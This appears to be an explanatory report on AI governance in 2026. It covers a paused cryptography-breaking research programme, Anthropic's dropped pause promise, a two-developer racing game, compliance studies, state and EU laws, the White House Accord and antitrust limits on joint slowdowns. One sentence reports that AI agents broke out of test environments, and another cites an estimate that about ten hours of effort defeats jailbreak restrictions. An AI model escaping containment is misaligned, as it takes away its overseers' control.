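The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause. Altman came closest to acknowledging government control when he said on a podcast on 6 December that the government had correctly decided that it gets to determine how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". Together, the reports make it likely that the government asked for some kind of pause. It is unclear whether the companies were free to refuse, and whether the pause covered all research on cryptography or only attacks on systems in use. Anthropic published papers on a theoretical quantum attack on certain post-quantum methods on 30 November, when its research had supposedly been on hold for weeks, but it may have finished that work before the pause.

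### Whether to slow the research as well as the publication

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts secrecy about the discoveries but opposes slowing research. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared the 2012 Turing Award, thinks companies should disclose threats to working systems carefully and allow time for repairs. But she argues that people can trust a cryptographic system only because experts have tried hard to break it. Slowing legitimate research would interrupt that testing without stopping adversaries, since mathematical discoveries may not stay within one country or a few companies.

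Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, reaches a similar conclusion. He told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

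One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. By those figures, the pause has used up about two thirds of the lead. The comparison is rough, because the lead in code-breaking may be larger or smaller than the general lead in AI. The proposed clearances might also exclude many of the best people, since American companies employ foreign experts around the world. The other source said the government could even classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and bar them from seeing it.

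The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. An attack that nobody has worked out can't leak, and AI companies largely oversee their own security. A finished method for breaking common encryption would be one of the most valuable things a spy could steal from them. In the same year, AI agents had broken out of test environments at more than one developer. If better protection for the results would take a few weeks, waiting for it before developing the attacks further would have little downside.

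That argument supports a short pause on turning known weaknesses into practical attacks. It is a much weaker reason to stop testing the post-quantum standards, because the whole internet is about to depend on them. If one of them has a flaw too, the best time to find it is before the move. Goldwasser's distinction between disclosure and discovery is therefore not enough, and we also need to distinguish research that mainly sharpens an attack on the old systems from research that examines the new ones. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the NSA does so.

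### What the companies had promised beforehand

OpenAI and Anthropic had both published rules for handling software flaws before they found the weaknesses. OpenAI's policy, from June 2025, is to report flaws privately to the people responsible for the software, and it deliberately leaves the publication date open. Anthropic's policy sets a default deadline of 90 days. Both policies suit a program with a maintainer who can repair it, but they give little guidance for when the problem is in a piece of mathematics that no one maintains.

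No developer had publicly committed in advance to how it would handle a break in cryptography that people rely on. In July Anthropic left the question open, writing that the answer would need input from academia, government and industry. By December the companies and the US government had decided how to handle this case, mostly in private and apparently with little involvement from academic cryptographers.

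Caputo and colleagues nevertheless quote Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, as saying that the companies must act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord", a voluntary agreement from September 2026. A promise to act responsibly would have been compatible with full publication, total silence or what the companies did. OpenAI's Charter is no more specific, since it only predicts that safety concerns will reduce publishing.

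The companies did more than their rules required. They told someone who could act, and they supported a public warning that might have damaged confidence in their services. They also set a date for moving their systems to the new standards. Outsiders can partly check whether they meet it, because a computer that connects to a website can detect which kind of cryptography the site uses. But the joint statement sets no date or condition for publishing the methods. The companies could still add one, for example by agreeing to publish once most internet traffic has moved to the new standards, and name an independent cryptographer to judge when that has happened.

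## Whether companies can govern themselves, and what law adds

A company can change the rules it sets for itself. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause if it could not make a stronger model safe enough. Most people who argued about the change agreed that advanced AI is dangerous. They disagreed about whether a developer could keep such a promise while its rivals carried on, and about what a company owes people who believed the promise.

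### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's case for dropping the promise has four premises:

1. The danger depends on all the leading developers, so a pause by one of them removes little of it.
2. A lone pause could still help by persuading governments to act, but only with clear evidence of danger.
3. Tests of AI models don't yet provide clear evidence.
4. No company can put the strongest safeguards in place on its own.

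If these are true, keeping the promise would sooner or later have meant a long pause with little benefit.

The best support for the claim about tests comes from biology. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

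On safeguards, Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which considers the highest of its security levels "currently not possible". That level is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, and RAND expects it to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

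The claim that governments need clear evidence is the least secure of the four, because it is a forecast about politics. In September 2026, Coxon's resignation led dozens of members of Congress to call for urgent action within three days, even though he had offered no new test results. A pause by one of the leading developers might have had a similar effect. Anthropic couldn't have known in February that Congress members would react this way to the resignation. Congress has not passed a law in response.

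### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, defends it mainly on other grounds. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he argues that a rigid promise is useful only if the people making it foresaw the future well enough, and that otherwise it makes the right choice harder later. He thinks the old policy failed this test and that it never had a voluntary pause as a core goal.

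His main evidence is the effect on Anthropic's own judgement. Crossing one of the higher thresholds could have meant pausing for years, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he expected it to grow.

Karnofsky also compares two of the old policy's targets. Protection against jailbreaks was difficult but achievable, and he believes Anthropic did much better at it because the policy had made it a public goal that many departments had to support. The safeguards for the next level were so far from achievable that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work or keep making routine improvements. He concludes that companies should make ambitious but achievable promises.

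Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubts that the work on jailbreaks was much of a success. He estimates that about ten hours of effort will defeat the restrictions on almost any model, which would hardly delay someone building a biological weapon, though he admits he has spent only about five hours thinking about the question. The jailbreak work is also weaker support for the new policy than Karnofsky suggests, because staff did it under a policy that threatened to delay models if they failed. Karnofsky thinks the prospect of embarrassment motivated people more than the threat of a pause. The new policy keeps the prospect of embarrassment but removes most of the threat, so it will test whether he is right.

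Finally, Karnofsky expects that a company that paused alone would seem to be raising a false alarm. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it couldn't show that the risk was low, and more than nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused during that time would have seemed deluded and helped its rivals recruit staff and raise money. He can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, and has described them in a private document. Publishing it would let outsiders hold the company to it.

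A short pause may hurt a company much less than he fears. OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and still released Astra in September. We can infer little from this about a pause lasting years, but a company could promise a short one.

### The charge of broken promises

Zvi Mowshowitz doesn't claim that Anthropic should have paused simply because it had said it would. His charge, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is about trust:

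1. Anthropic let people think the promise was firm.
2. People made decisions because of it.
3. Someone who breaks a promise that others relied on should lose some of their trust, even if breaking it was the right choice.

There is good evidence that Anthropic gave the impression of a firm promise. Evan Hubinger once told a critic that the policy's conditions for pausing were very clear, and called the critic's doubts lazy. Habryka recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy's lines were clearly stated, not that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that the early text and many employees' remarks had made the promises sound much firmer than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement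 and included himself in the criticism.

The exception in version 2's footnote, which Anthropic's defenders can cite, depended on a rival being less careful, whereas under the new policy Anthropic may be the first to pass a threshold.

It is harder to show how much people relied on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic had used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to legislate. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment but disputed the point about legislation. He saw the policy as a way to show that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them.

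The timing also looks bad for Anthropic. Thomas says staff could read early discussion of something like the new policy in January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for it the next month. In May 2025 the company still publicly described its policy as a commitment. That wasn't false, because the company had not yet decided to change course. But people outside the company kept relying on the promise for most of a year without knowing that its own adviser on the policy wanted to remove it.

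Karnofsky could be right that the promise was a mistake, and Mowshowitz could also be right that breaking it should have consequences. They disagree about how people should react to the next such change. Karnofsky wants critics to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a promise is bad. Mowshowitz replies that people's anger was the only thing enforcing the promise. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger, because Karnofsky himself relies on embarrassment to make the new goals work, and a company has little to be embarrassed about if nobody minds when it drops a public goal.

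### The options Anthropic had

To assess the change, Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could openly drop the promise and offer more transparency in return. Williams and Freund prefer the third option, although they were at first rather negative about the change.

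Their conclusion depends on a premise they share with Anthropic, that one company pausing alone would achieve little. It also depends on how likely Anthropic was to pause under the old policy. They already thought this unlikely, so they believe less was lost than it might seem. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports.

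Williams and Freund suggest another option besides these three. Anthropic could promise a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, whatever its rivals did. They also point out that if the problem is one of collective action, then by its own reasoning the company should push harder for regulation than it had by then. Chris Painter of METR, also quoted by Mowshowitz, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

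### A game with two developers

A simple game shows why a lone promise is hard to keep, and what might help. Suppose that two developers, A and B, each choose in every period whether to hold back or race. They receive these payoffs, in arbitrary units of benefit to themselves:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

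If they play only once, racing earns A 1 more than holding back, whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If A promises unconditionally to hold back and keeps the promise, B races and gets 4 while A gets 0.

The result can change if the game repeats. Let a payoff in the next period be worth *d* times as much as the same payoff now, so that a patient developer has a *d* close to 1. Suppose also that both hold back until one of them detects the other racing, after which both race for good. A developer that races for one period gains 1 immediately. If its rival detects this, it loses 2 in every later period, because it gets 1 instead of 3. The value today of that loss is

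2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ + … = 2*d*/(1 − *d*)

Holding back pays if the chance of detection, *p*, times this loss is at least as large as the gain of 1:

*p* ≥ (1 − *d*)/(2*d*)

The chance of detection per period has to be at least 12.5% for *d* = 0.8 and at least 50% for *d* = 0.5. If *d* is below one third, even certain detection isn't enough. Conditional promises can therefore work between patient developers who can see what the other is doing. Outside assessors with access to both companies would raise the chance of detection.

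The game leaves out a lot, including mistakes by monitors. If they wrongly report racing in 5% of periods, mutual restraint has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten periods (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), so real agreements need milder punishments and a way to resolve disputes. The race may also end. A developer that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead has little reason to care about later periods, so restraint could fail when it matters most. The payoffs also cover only the two developers, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on everyone else.

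Karnofsky strongly doubts that the prisoner's dilemma describes today's industry. In the game, both developers prefer mutual restraint to a race. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than pause too. If B believes it can overtake A, for example, it might value a race at 3 and mutual restraint at only 2. A threat to resume racing would then not deter B, because B wants the race. With more than two developers, one company like B may be enough to break up an agreement among the others.

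A law could work even on such a company, because a penalty doesn't depend on what the rival does. In the original game, a developer always gains 1 by racing. If a regulator detects racing 12.5% of the time, a fine above 8 makes holding back the better choice in every period. At 50% detection, a fine above 2 is enough. Deterring B would take a larger fine, because B gains more by racing.

### How well companies have kept their promises

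The most detailed study of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), examines the commitments that companies made to the Biden White House from July 2023. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. It checks 16 companies against each indicator, counting only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

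The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, all scored at least 60%. The weakest area was protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did. They also have good reason to keep security details private, since these could help a thief. Some companies that scored zero for protecting model weights mostly don't develop models. The low score therefore probably overstates the failure, but it shows how little the public could verify more than a year after most companies had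 signed. The study also can't show what the commitments changed, because companies may have done many of these things anyway.

Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the text of the commitments. The original version covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the White House set up no mechanism to monitor compliance. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would prove that a company has fulfilled them, and that companies report on their progress, for instance after six months.

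The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on what they do, whether or not they promised to do it. Seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They used the American grading scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0, and the institute averaged their grades. In the table, "existential safety" covers preparations for AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

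| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. They advised Anthropic to reverse its change. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the report suggests that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

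The ranking is more informative than the exact grades. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. Reviewers could weight the evidence as they saw fit. But the finding about pause promises doesn't depend on the grades, because readers can compare the old and new policies. The evidence predates the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's partial halt of Astra, which was the first real test of such a promise.

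### What the laws require

Three laws turn parts of these promises into legal duties. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and its code of practice gives developers a recognised way to comply.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
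|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must publish and follow it | Must publish and follow it | Must follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside assessment | Not required, but the developer must disclose how far it used outsiders | Not required | Required for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
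| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes |

SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own published framework or to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the developer still writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore mainly prevents a company from quietly breaking a rule it still publishes. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite would have met the publication requirement, since the company announced the change and explained it at length.

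Companies can also choose which document the law applies to. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose. If a company makes its strongest promises in a different document, the legal duty to follow its framework may not cover them, though the ban on misleading statements might.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further than California's law by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. New York's law still sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates a state office to oversee developers.

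The European code comes closest to the promise that Anthropic dropped. A company that signs it agrees to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must give its reasons to the AI Office. Under the Act, the European Commission can demand information, evaluate the model itself and overrule the company's decision to continue in Europe by ordering it to restrict or withdraw the model.

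Whether the fines would deter a company depends on what it would gain by breaking the rules. A large developer under SB 53 has annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Such a fine would do little to deter a company that expected to earn $100 million from an early release, even if it were certain to get caught. The European maximum for a company of the same size would be about 3% of annual revenue. The American laws probably deter companies more through publicity than through fines, because an official finding that a company lied about safety could drive away customers and expose it to lawsuits.

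The US government has also shown that it can stop a model without a new law. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of Anthropic releasing it in June 2026, using an export-control directive and citing national security. The order was much stronger than anything in SB 53, but also much less predictable, because no published threshold specified in advance what would trigger it.

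### The White House accord

Federal rules specifically for advanced AI remain mostly voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump signed an executive order in June that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. OpenAI responded that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments" and called for mandatory evaluation, according to the law firm Haug Partners. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote a bill to make reporting and monitoring compulsory, according to another law firm, King & Spalding. It would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI and require developers to take part.

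The administration chose another voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

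The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* reports that he also compared the accord to a constitution.

The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

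| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up a staff team that checks how safe its models are |
| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check that it is keeping to the accord |

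These dates make the accord easier to check than the commitments of 2023, since outsiders can see on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first the auditors may have little to audit against. The wording on the board committee is even softer, since the companies "will aim" to have it meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

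The accord calls for an outside auditor and a board committee that hears from the auditor directly, neither of which California or New York requires. Their value depends on details that the companies still control. If the companies choose and pay the auditor, decide what it can see and keep its report private, the public will learn little. Congress could fix most of this by requiring every large developer to hire an auditor from an approved list and publish the auditor's conclusions.

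### Proposals for a joint slowdown

None of these American rules addresses the speed of the race. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request makes strategic sense, since a developer can hold back more safely if it can verify that others are doing the same.

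Executives have supported the idea with conditions. Before the letter appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that each proposal would take effect only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on the same verifiable terms. A company that makes such a promise therefore doesn't have to act on it until somebody else has negotiated the agreement. None of the proposals specified what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

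Dario Amodei became more specific in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

A law imposing the waiting period would have to cover every serious competitor. One estimate put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones, so a 90-day wait that applied only to American companies could use up the whole lead. The same wait for everyone would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged. American law can't bind a developer in China that has no business in the United States, so the proposal needs either an international agreement or American willingness to give up some of the lead.

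David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. The term means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. The charge relies on three premises: that strict rules are expensive to follow, that the largest companies can afford this better than newcomers, and that they support the rules for this reason. The first two are often true. Outside testing costs about the same whether a company has a million customers or a hundred, and a wait before the next model could protect whichever company is ahead when the law takes effect.

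The claim about motive is weaker. Government power to block training would fall mainly on the few companies that train the strongest models, including Anthropic. A law can also exempt small developers, as SB 53 does for its most demanding duties. And a rule that benefits a company can still be good for the public. Legislators can guard against capture by checking who each clause would burden and by having people outside the leading companies draft the thresholds.

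### The antitrust objection

If legislation fails, the companies could try to agree among themselves to slow down, but American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers pay for access to better models, so in their view a slowdown gives them less for their money.

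The plaintiffs have to show that the companies had an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar conduct by competitors isn't enough by itself. Executives who praise the same idea in public may just share an opinion. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a new rule, even one that would reduce competition. An appeal for legislation, like Amodei's, therefore carries much less antitrust risk than a private agreement to delay the next model.

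An actual agreement to slow down would carry a greater antitrust risk, and good intentions might not be a sufficient defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous and left that judgement to Congress. AI companies that agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument. They would have a better case for sharing test results or agreeing on a common safety standard, as long as each company decided for itself when to release a model.

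Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on the question in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, and a favourable answer would remove much of the risk of a federal case. But it wouldn't stop subscribers from suing, so companies that want to agree on a delay, not just on how to test their models, probably need Congress to change the law.
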